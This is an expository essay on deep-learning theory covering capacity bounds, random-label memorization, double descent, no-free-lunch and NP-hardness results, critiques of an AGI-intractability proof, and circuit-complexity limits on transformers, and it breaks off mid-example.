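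Whether a natural task has such structure is an empirical question. The success of networks on CIFAR-10 is strong evidence that recognizing objects is far easier than learning an arbitrary smooth function of 3,072 inputs, but it doesn't explain why. Researchers can estimate intrinsic dimension from the images, whereas the theorems about composition assume the structure they need. Bengio and LeCun offered a more general reason for optimism, that useful assumptions about the physical world, such as that nearby points belong together, tend to be simple to state. On a task with no structure beyond smoothness, Stone's rate limits deep networks as it does any other method.

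## Capacity bounds and networks with more parameters than data

Stone's rate depends on how smooth the target function is. Another group of theorems, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began around 1970, limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. This limit depends on how many different functions the learner could output. For networks with more weights than training examples, the limit is usually vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing, but this does not imply that the network will fail. The theorems are correct, and very large networks often generalize well. Many people wrongly concluded from the vacuous limits that such networks would overfit, matching the accidents of their training data and failing on anything new.

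### Shattering and VC dimension

A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points 0 or 1, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension V of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

For example, one class consists of the functions that output 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 for all others. This class shatters any single number, because the threshold can be above or below it. It cannot shatter a pair, because no threshold gives the smaller number a 1 and the larger a 0, so V is 1. Straight lines in the plane, with either side labeled 1, shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so V is 3. They cannot produce the XOR labeling on the corners of a square, which a single threshold unit cannot produce either.

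A threshold unit with d inputs has V = d + 1, the same as its number of adjustable parameters. But the two numbers can be very different. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves sin(αx), with one parameter and infinite VC dimension, because a large α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably chosen points. For standard neural networks, V does grow with the number of weights.

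### The bound on the gap

If someone picks a function before seeing m random examples, the chance that its error on those examples differs from its error on new data by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). But a learner picks its function after seeing the examples, so a guarantee has to cover every function it might pick. For a class of K functions, the chance that at least one has such a gap is at most 2Ke^(−2mε²).

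A neural network's class is infinite, but functions that give the same labels to the relevant points can count as one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that it is enough to count the labelings the class can produce on 2m points, the training examples and an imaginary second sample of the same size. If V is below 2m, there are at most (2em/V)^V of them, where e is about 2.718. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring a term of 1/m, the training and test errors of every function in the class then differ by at most

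√[(V(ln(2m/V) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m].

Theorists call this a uniform convergence bound, because it covers the whole class at once.

Suppose the task is to tell animals from vehicles in the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and let δ be 5 percent. For a threshold unit with 10 inputs, V is 11 and the gap is at most 4.8 percentage points. For a network with 1.6 million weights, if V is also about 1.6 million, it exceeds 2m and the formula no longer applies. The network may be able to produce all 2^100,000 labelings of 100,000 images, and using that number gives a bound of √(2 ln 2), or about 118 percentage points.

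The gap is therefore at most 118 percentage points, which is true of every classifier. Concluding that the network will overfit also requires assuming that the actual gap is close to the bound, which the theorem does not support. The bound is loose even for small hypothesis classes. With 50,000 images, it guarantees a gap below 10 points only if V is below about 60.

Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise argue that a finite V is necessary for a guarantee that holds for any data, but that a learner can do well without one. They attribute the belief that a learner without a guarantee won't do well to "classical statistical intuition" rather than to the theory.

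### The worst distribution

A related theorem does prove that learners fail. Suppose the class shatters V points, each point is labeled by a coin toss, and the examples are drawn from these points at random. Some function in the class labels all the points correctly, but a learner trained on m examples has at most m of the labels and can do no better than chance on the others. Its average error is therefore at least ½(1 − m/V). With V at 1.6 million and m at 50,000, this bound is about 48 percent. The theorem applies to every learner, but the labels in this example have no pattern to learn. The no-free-lunch theorems use a similar construction.

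In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), Eric Baum and David Haussler proved upper and lower bounds on the number of training examples that networks of threshold units need. Suppose a network with W weights and N units misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of its training examples. If the number of examples is at least on the order of (W/ε) log(N/ε), the network will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of new ones. Conversely, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, any learner with fewer than about W/ε examples will fail on some distributions.

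Textbooks turned this into a rule of thumb that an error rate of 10 percent takes about ten times as many examples as weights. By this rule, a network with 1.6 million weights would need 16 million images, 320 times as many as CIFAR-10 provides for training. The rule ignores the constants in the theorem, but it is reasonable advice for someone who needs a guarantee. It can be wrong as a forecast for a particular task, because the theorem's requirement holds only for some distributions.

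### Breiman's question and Bartlett's answer

By the mid-1990s, researchers knew that networks often did better than this rule implied. In a 1995 essay about refereeing papers for a neural network conference, the statistician Leo Breiman listed questions that theorists had not answered, including "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?"

Peter Bartlett proposed an answer in 1998, in a paper whose subtitle is "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network." He studied two-layer networks of units whose output rises smoothly, with the absolute values of the weights into each unit adding up to at most A. Ignoring some logarithmic factors, he proved that the error rate on new data is at most an estimate from the training data plus a term of order

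A³√((log d)/m),

where d is the number of inputs. The number of hidden units does not appear, so a huge network can have a useful guarantee if its weights are small. Bartlett suggested that this might explain why networks with far more weights than examples generalize. The cube of A makes the bound loose in practice, but the result showed that counting weights was not the only way to measure a network's capacity.

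### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much large networks could memorize. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and then trained them again after replacing every training label with a random one. These are results without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

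| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (Inception) | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Convolutional (Inception) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. The networks also memorized labels for images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fit all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95 percent of the random labels.

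The random-label runs come close to the worst case in the theorem, and the networks fail as it requires. The runs also show why no bound of the classical kind can explain the success on true labels. The network, the images and the training procedure are the same in both cases, so a bound that depends only on these is also the same. It must allow for the convolutional network's 90-point gap on random labels, even though the gap on true labels is 14 points. The two networks in the table also have similar numbers of weights, and both can memorize random labels, but their test accuracies on true labels differ by 33 points.

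Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorize n examples with d inputs each. A weighted sum of the inputs, using d weights, turns each example into a single number, and the examples are sorted by these numbers from lowest to highest. The network has n hidden units, each activated by one example and all those after it. The first example activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to give the right answer. The second example also activates the second unit, whose output weight can correct the answer there without changing the answer for the first example, and so on. For 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs each, 103,072 weights are enough.

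Regularization, such as penalizing large weights or training on randomly cropped images, reduces overfitting, but it cannot be the main reason that these networks generalize. The convolutional network's test accuracy was 89 percent with both measures and 86 percent without them. On ImageNet, removing all such measures lowered accuracy from 78 to 60 percent.

### Double descent

Statistics courses often teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets larger. The error falls while the model captures more of the pattern, then rises as it starts to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They found that test error peaks around the size at which a model can first fit its training data perfectly, then falls again, a pattern they called double descent. In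 one experiment, they trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Test error peaked near 40,000 weights, the number of images times the number of classes.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern deep networks in 2019. They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after randomizing 15 percent of the training labels. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the size at which the networks became able to fit all the training labels, and fell again. More data moved the peak toward larger networks, and in some cases quadrupling the number of examples made a network of the same size perform worse.

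According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can derive the curve rigorously for linear regression and some related models, but a complete theory for deep networks remains elusive. Linear regression shows what is going on. Suppose there are n examples with p independent, normally distributed features, and the labels include noise of variance σ². Training finds the best-fitting weights and, if many settings fit perfectly, picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The noise then adds to the expected squared error on new data by

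- σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1, and
- σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1.

| Number of weights p, with n = 100 examples | Added squared error, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

When p is close to n, few settings of the weights fit the data, and fitting the noise usually requires large weights. With 10,000 features, training can spread the noise over thousands of tiny weights, whose effects on a new example mostly cancel.

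Good predictions require more than spreading the noise, because training can dilute the real pattern in the same way. In 2020 Bartlett and colleagues worked out when linear regression can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible, which they called benign overfitting. Roughly, a few strong features must carry the pattern while a great many weak ones absorb the noise. Suppose the pattern depends on one feature with variance 1, and there are also a million irrelevant features, each with variance one-millionth. With 100 examples, training shrinks the useful weight by only about 1 percent, and the irrelevant features add about 0.0001σ² to the squared error.

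### The dispute over uniform convergence

After the random-label experiments, many theorists tried to save uniform convergence by applying it only to the networks that gradient descent is likely to find, such as those with small weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this may not work either. They trained five-layer networks on m handwritten digits, for different values of m. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but several recent bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights grew with m. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, propose seven tests for a good theory, and a bound that grows while test error falls fails one of them.

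Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence fails in some simple cases. In one, each example has a signal that determines its label and a long list of random numbers. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent learns the signal but also stores the random numbers of its training examples. On a new example, the stored numbers hardly matter, so the test error is tiny. But if the sign of every random number in the training set is reversed, the classifier gets almost all of the reversed set wrong, because the stored numbers now push it toward the wrong labels. The reversed set was just as likely to occur as the original.

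So for a typical training set, gradient descent could have produced, from other data, a classifier with almost no test error but almost 100 percent error on this set. A uniform bound must hold for that classifier, so it is close to 1 even if every classifier in the class has almost no test error.

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, proved that bounds on only the opposite gap, where a model does worse on new data than in training, also fail if they have to hold for a family of distributions rather than a single one. One could argue that this is the only gap that matters. They also proved, by another method, that these classifiers generalize when they separate the training examples by nearly the widest possible margin, though those that reach half of it can fail badly. The limitation therefore applies to a method of proof, and Nagarajan and Kolter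 were right to write "may" in their title. They also pointed out that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that theorists have had suitable tools for decades. One is a bound that gives each function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

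test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

If functions with short descriptions get more weight, a network that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P(h)) of about 0.69C. The guarantee then depends on the network that training found, however large the class is, so unlike VC dimension, it can distinguish learning from memorizing. For 50,000 images, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 26 points. But a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories almost never compresses below about 166,000 bits, which makes the bound vacuous.

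Wilson cites a 2022 result that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, with 95 percent confidence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) then gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, but only for models so compressed that their text was ungrammatical. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) needed less compression because it treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point. It proved that a 70-billion-parameter model stored at about two bits per weight is wrong in its top guess for the next token at most 58 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. This guarantee covers only new continuations of text in the dataset, not new text.

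Language models also have fewer parameters relative to their training data than image networks do. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, so by that count models trained this way are not overparameterized. In a typical case, the paper's bound puts the loss on new tokens at most about 1.8 units above a training loss of about 2, while random guessing gives about 11. The bound gets tighter as models grow.

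These results show that the older theory can guarantee that some very large networks generalize, but they do not refute Nagarajan and Kolter, who constructed cases in which even bounds of the type Wilson favors are nearly vacuous. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an explanation. Most of the useful bounds apply to a compressed or otherwise modified network, while Nagarajan and Kolter want a bound for the network that developers trained. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the compression bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson answers that both neural networks and real-world data favor simple patterns, but agrees that it is still unknown why larger networks favor them more strongly. The older theory therefore does not fully explain why large networks generalize.

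### Who said that large networks must overfit

The capacity theorems do not imply that large models will overfit. Baum and Haussler wrote that learners with too few examples would fail on some distributions. Geman and colleagues were more pessimistic in 1992, but they argued from slow convergence and small experiments rather than from VC dimension. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a common but mistaken account when it describes large models as ones that "were predicted by the theory to overfit but did not."

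The clearest source for the general expectation is a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie and colleagues. Wilson quotes its warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly." This claim about typical cases was wrong about many deep networks, and not all specialists shared it. Wilson also quotes David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Manfred Opper and colleagues had described double descent by 1989. Researchers were suggesting by 2018 that textbooks might need an update, according to *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024).

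The claim that theory proved large networks must overfit is therefore mostly later folklore, but many researchers did expect that they usually would. This expectation had some basis in experience, since models just large enough to fit noisy data perfectly often generalize badly.

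## No-free-lunch and intractability proofs against general learners

The capacity bounds did not imply that a large network would fail, but other theorems prove that every learner fails on some problems. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had proved in 1988 that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can train even a three-unit network on every set of examples it could fit. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues used a related result to argue that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like AI. These theorems concern the average over all problems or the hardest ones. They apply to vision, language or human behavior only if those tasks are just as hard, which none of the proofs establishes.

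### Counting the labelings

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, scored learners only on inputs outside their training data. He proved that for any two learners, each has the lower expected error on, loosely speaking, "as many" targets as the other. If all targets get equal weight, every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and none was tasty. Four of the 256 labelings are still possible:

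| Which of the two untried kinds are tasty | Correct guesses by a learner that says "neither" | Correct guesses by a learner that says "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 |

Each learner averages one correct guess out of two. The same count gives the same average for any other guess and any other results on the first six kinds, so every learner averages 50 percent correct over all 256 labelings.

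Giving every labeling equal weight is equivalent to labeling each input by a coin toss, so earlier labels carry no information about later ones. Almost all such labelings are patternless, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given list of labels. Short programs are far fewer than lists, so fewer than one in 500,000 lists of 1,000 labels has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list.

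This also explains why Wolpert's theorem doesn't contradict Vapnik and Chervonenkis's. Their bound implies that if a small class of functions contains one that fits a large training set well, that function will probably do well on new data too. When the labels are coin tosses, a small class almost never contains such a function. When it does, the fit is luck, and the function still gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

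### What the theorem leaves open

Researchers often cite the theorem as a reason to design a special learner for each problem, but Wolpert reads it differently. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats the uniform distribution over problems as a tool for proving other results, not as an assumption he recommends. His main example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several methods on held-out data and uses the one that did best. Choosing the one that did worst gives better results on just as many targets as cross-validation does. Wolpert thinks everyone is right to prefer cross-validation, but says that nobody has formalized the assumption that justifies it. The fact that the real world is not uniform doesn't justify it, because a non-uniform world could favor either procedure.

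Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because his claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on the uniform distribution, which he has given no reason to accept. Without that assumption, it still follows that any fixed rule for getting from data to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. They add that many standard algorithms are not fixed rules of this kind, because they take a hypothesis class as a second input. Learning theory can show that such algorithms do nearly as well as the class allows. This is a good defense of the algorithms, but it doesn't explain why one class, such as the functions a large neural network can compute, should suit so many different tasks.

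Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose that real data and neural networks both favor simplicity. They tested this in several ways:

- They turned tables of data, on matters such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted well, although neighboring pixels had nothing to do with each other.
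- They measured the probability that GPT-3 models gave to number sequences produced by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer.
- They generated strings of ten binary symbols with GPT-2 networks whose weights were still random. Repetitive strings were exponentially more likely than complex ones.

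The last experiment is the most informative about the networks themselves, since GPT-3 could have learned its preference from its training text. But ten-symbol strings are very different from real tasks, and networks have trouble with parity, which shows that they don't favor everything with a short description.

Goldblum and colleagues also argue that choosing the right learner for each problem does not require a human expert. Suppose a program tries 100 million models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. With 99 percent probability, the chosen model's accuracy on those examples is within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on new data. The program can therefore make the choice automatically, as long as one of the models suits the problem.

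### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorem came up in a public argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialized. He argued mostly from human limits, such as people being worse at chess than machines because they can't hold enough positions in memory. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In The Decoder's account, it was Hassabis who raised the theorem, conceding that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he said that brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given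 enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth coauthor use the no-free-lunch theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) to argue that definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task are infeasible. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each.

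Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no finite system can do everything, though simple counting is enough to show this. Specifying an arbitrary yes-or-no function of 60 binary inputs takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 10¹⁸. The theorem gives much less support to their preference for specialized systems. In Wolpert's average, a learner that does well on every task people care about does worse on patternless tasks that nobody needs done. The energy argument assumes that tasks have little in common, but Goldblum and colleagues review how transformers replaced specialized programs for vision and language, which suggests that tasks share a lot. One of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives simpler environments more weight, so a uniform average has little bearing on it.

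LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagreed mainly about what "general" means. Both accept that finite learners have to specialize to some extent, and the theorem doesn't determine how broad a useful specialty can be.

### Training a three-node network

Wolpert's theorem does not account for computing time. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, by Blum and Rivest, proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit classify a given set of examples correctly.

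Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem into a training set. Given a group of n people and a list of committees, the problem is to divide the people into two teams so that no committee falls entirely within one team. The network gets one binary input per person, and the examples are:

- all zeros, labeled +
- for each person, a 1 in that person's position and zeros elsewhere, labeled −
- for each committee, a 1 for every member and zeros elsewhere, labeled +.

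Suppose for now that the output is + only when both hidden units are on. The first hidden unit is on when c + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ > 0, so the all-zeros example requires c > 0. Each person's own example has to turn off at least one hidden unit. The person goes on team 1 if it turns off the first unit and on team 2 otherwise. For everyone on team 1, c + aᵢ ≤ 0, so aᵢ ≤ −c. If a committee of k people were all on team 1, the first unit's total for that committee would be at most c − kc, which is never positive, so the unit would be off and the network would mislabel the committee. The same reasoning applies to team 2, so any weights that fit the examples give a valid division.

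Conversely, any valid division gives suitable weights. The first unit can use c = ½, with aᵢ = −1 for people on team 1 and aᵢ = n for everyone else. Each committee has at least one member from outside team 1, whose weight outweighs the combined −1s of any members on team 1. Blum and Rivest then added six examples that stop the output unit from combining the hidden units in any other way. A fast method for finding weights would therefore solve the committee problem, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

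Blum and Rivest took this as further support for the view that training neural networks is "intrinsically difficult", and said it implied that methods such as backpropagation were likely to run slowly. Their more careful formal claim was that, for any training algorithm, some sets of examples will be hard for this network, though a different network or input encoding might make the same examples easy.

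Training a three-node network whose output unit computes XOR is NP-complete when inputs can take three values. But a single-layer perceptron that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any examples that this network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) rightly concludes only that the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect a training procedure to find them. Later theorems extended the hardness results to the max(0, …) units of modern networks, in one case even when the number of inputs is fixed. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023), which proves the fixed-input case, acknowledges that an approximately optimal network is often enough in practice. But approximation alone doesn't remove the worst-case hardness, since Stephen Judd showed in 1987 that, for some networks,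 even getting two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete.

### Why larger networks can be easier to train

In Blum and Rivest's theorem, the learner must find weights for one particular network of three units, a requirement theorists call proper learning. An improper learner may output any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and Zhao warns that a proof that proper learning is hard does not automatically apply to it. Someone who only wants good predictions does not need the learner to output a three-unit network.

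Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, explain why extra units help training. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, m. If the earlier weights are set at random and held fixed, the vectors of hidden-unit responses to the m examples will generally be linearly independent. Fitting the labels then means solving m linear equations in at least m unknowns, which is easy. A network trained this way would overfit, they say, but the argument suggests that training gets easier as networks grow.

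In one experiment, researchers labeled random inputs with a random network of 60 hidden units, then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units to reproduce its outputs. The larger networks learned much faster, even though the smallest was already big enough to match those outputs. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) accordingly describes its hardness theorems for small networks as "not at odds" with the successful training of overparameterized ones.

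Some hardness results hold however large the trained network is. Livni and colleagues also review theorems about improper learning, in which an algorithm may output any kind of function. Under cryptographic and similar assumptions, no efficient algorithm can predict well on all data that small two-layer networks could have labeled. Two-layer networks of smooth units are learnable in polynomial time if their weights are small enough, but the guarantee is useless in practice because the bound on the running time grows so quickly. When the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most 3, it grows at least as fast as the 55th power of the number of inputs. The success of large networks must therefore depend partly on real data being easier than the worst case.

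### The 2024 proof about human-like AI

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues wrote that they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, and concluded that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, set out the proof and argued that it does not support the intractability claim. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, published the reply in 2026.

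The proof concerns an idealized engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and human responses to them. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited length that gives a suitable response noticeably more often than chance. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some efficient method solves AI-by-Learning, whatever distribution the examples come from.
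2. Take a source of examples, each with a yes-or-no label, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than chance.
3. Run the method on the examples and test its output on new ones. If it clearly beats chance, the first alternative is true, and otherwise the second is.
4. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these alternatives apart is intractable, under standard assumptions.
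5. So no efficient method solves AI-by-Learning.

The problem is the phrase "whatever distribution" in step 1, which covers any distribution from which an efficient program could draw examples, including one whose labels come from a cryptographic hash function. The proof therefore shows that every efficient learner fails on some such distribution, a result Guerzhoy describes as well known in outline since the 1980s. A conclusion about human-like AI also requires showing that human behavior is one of the distributions on which learners fail. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter for human behavior in the informal discussion and for an arbitrary distribution in the proof, which makes the missing premise easy to overlook.

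Guerzhoy points out that the same argument would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, or even to do the trivial task of telling bright images from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues answered the charge of being unrealistic by saying that they had given the engineer ideal conditions, so the real task could only be harder. But they also required her method to work on every distribution, which makes her task harder than the real one, so the result is not a lower bound on the real task's difficulty. According to Guerzhoy, they also consider it important that the distributions are restricted to those a program can sample efficiently, but a great many of these look nothing like human behavior. Other work in cognitive science has continued to cite the theorem as showing that AI cannot scale up to human cognition.

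The low standard of success in AI-by-Learning also counts against the broad conclusion. If learning human behavior were intractable in this sense, efficient learners could not beat chance by a useful margin in complex situations. Yet language models predict what people write far better than chance. A defender could fairly reply that the theorem is asymptotic and that writing is only one kind of human behavior, but then the theorem doesn't support a forecast about AI systems built in the short run.

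Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and thinks a repaired proof is conceivable. It would need a mathematical definition of human-like behavior and would have to allow for learners whose biases happen to suit that behavior. A proof based on the claim that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose outputs nobody can learn to predict, would have to account for people's limited working memory and their use of paper for long calculations. The learning problem may become much easier if the training data include the written steps or a program for the same algorithm.

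### Assumptions that are still unproved

Wolpert's theorem is unconditional, but the intractability results depend on unproved assumptions. Blum and Rivest's theorem rules out efficient training only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. In a survey of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy classifies van Rooij and colleagues' argument as one about learnability and notes that such arguments may also need the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with a small chance of error. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The assumption about BPP and the cryptographic assumptions behind the results on improper learning are also unproved, since each would imply that P ≠ NP.

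The theorems assume that P ≠ NP, but nearly all complexity theorists expect this to be true, so the assumption is a weak reason to dismiss them. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes produced human beings, and no efficient process can produce anything with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks that anyone forced to choose should prefer P = NP. This is a problem for the claim that human-level language is intractable to produce by any means, but less so for van Rooij and colleagues. Their theorem is about learning from recorded behavior, and evolution had no recordings of human behavior to learn from.

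## Complexity limits on transformers and the claim that they cannot reason

The intractability proofs are about how hard it is to learn a task. Other theorems are about what a transformer can compute even with the best possible weights, and some people have taken these as proof that language models cannot reason. The theorems are correct, but most apply to a model that must answer immediately. A model that first writes out intermediate steps can compute much more. In late 2026, AI models proved several famous conjectures.

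### The depth of a single pass

Each layer of a transformer updates the lists of numbers for all positions in the text at the same time, so a longer text means more work per layer but no extra layers. A model with 100 layers performs 100 updates in sequence before it produces the next token, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

This parallel design makes large-scale training efficient. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, suggest that it also limits what transformers can compute, and that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. Tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one are likely to be difficult for such architectures.

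### Parity and nested brackets

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved the first theorems of this kind. The strongest are about hard attention, in which each attention head (the part of a layer that collects information from other positions) uses only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the input symbols so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with the length of the input. In a long enough string of 0s and 1s, at least one remaining digit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that digit changes the string's parity (whether it has an even or odd number of 1s), so the transformer gets the parity of some strings wrong.

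The same method works for nested brackets, where the task is to check that a string such as ([()]) closes every bracket in the right order. The first fifth of the string is set to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing ones, and up to a tenth of the symbols are fixed to capture attention. The remaining symbols can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on only c of them. By contrast, a hard-attention transformer can easily check that a string contains only 1s, because one head can look for a 0.

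Hahn proved a weaker limit for ordinary attention. Under certain smoothness assumptions, a single digit affects the output less and less as the string grows, so the probability the model assigns to its answer on parity falls toward 50%. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed that layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a layer's numbers, can keep this probability high in a transformer they constructed to compute parity.

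People still read too much into the theorem. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites Hahn for the claim that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale", which is true only with hard attention. Hahn was more careful, suggesting that since transformers work so well in practice, models too weak for the formal languages of theoretical linguistics may still approximate natural language well.

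### Threshold circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers ordinary attention. It relates transformers to circuits made of threshold gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers for all input lengths n and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially in n. Parity is in TC⁰ because Gamba's two-layer machine computes it with one hidden unit per square. Multiplication and division of whole numbers of any length are also in TC⁰.

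The theorem is that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers, answers in one pass and stores each number in at most c log₂ n bits. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and real models typically use 16 or 32 bits. The proof converts the transformer into a circuit:

1. A function of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit with three layers and polynomially many gates can look up the answer. This takes care of the attention scores and of all the calculations at a single position.
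2. Attention also adds up n numbers. Threshold circuits can do this in a fixed number of layers.
3. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of circuit layers, and so does the whole transformer.

*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice.

If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal presented this as a "potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm", but made clear that the limits apply only to large enough inputs and exact solutions, and that the theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. They also proved that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate a threshold circuit with d layers if the input includes a description of the circuit.

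### Rearranging five books

Suppose that five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and a model has to work out their order after a list of n instructions. The first four might be:

| Instruction | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two books | BACDE |
| Move the last book to the front | EBACD |
| Swap the first two books | BEACD |
| Reverse the order | DCAEB |

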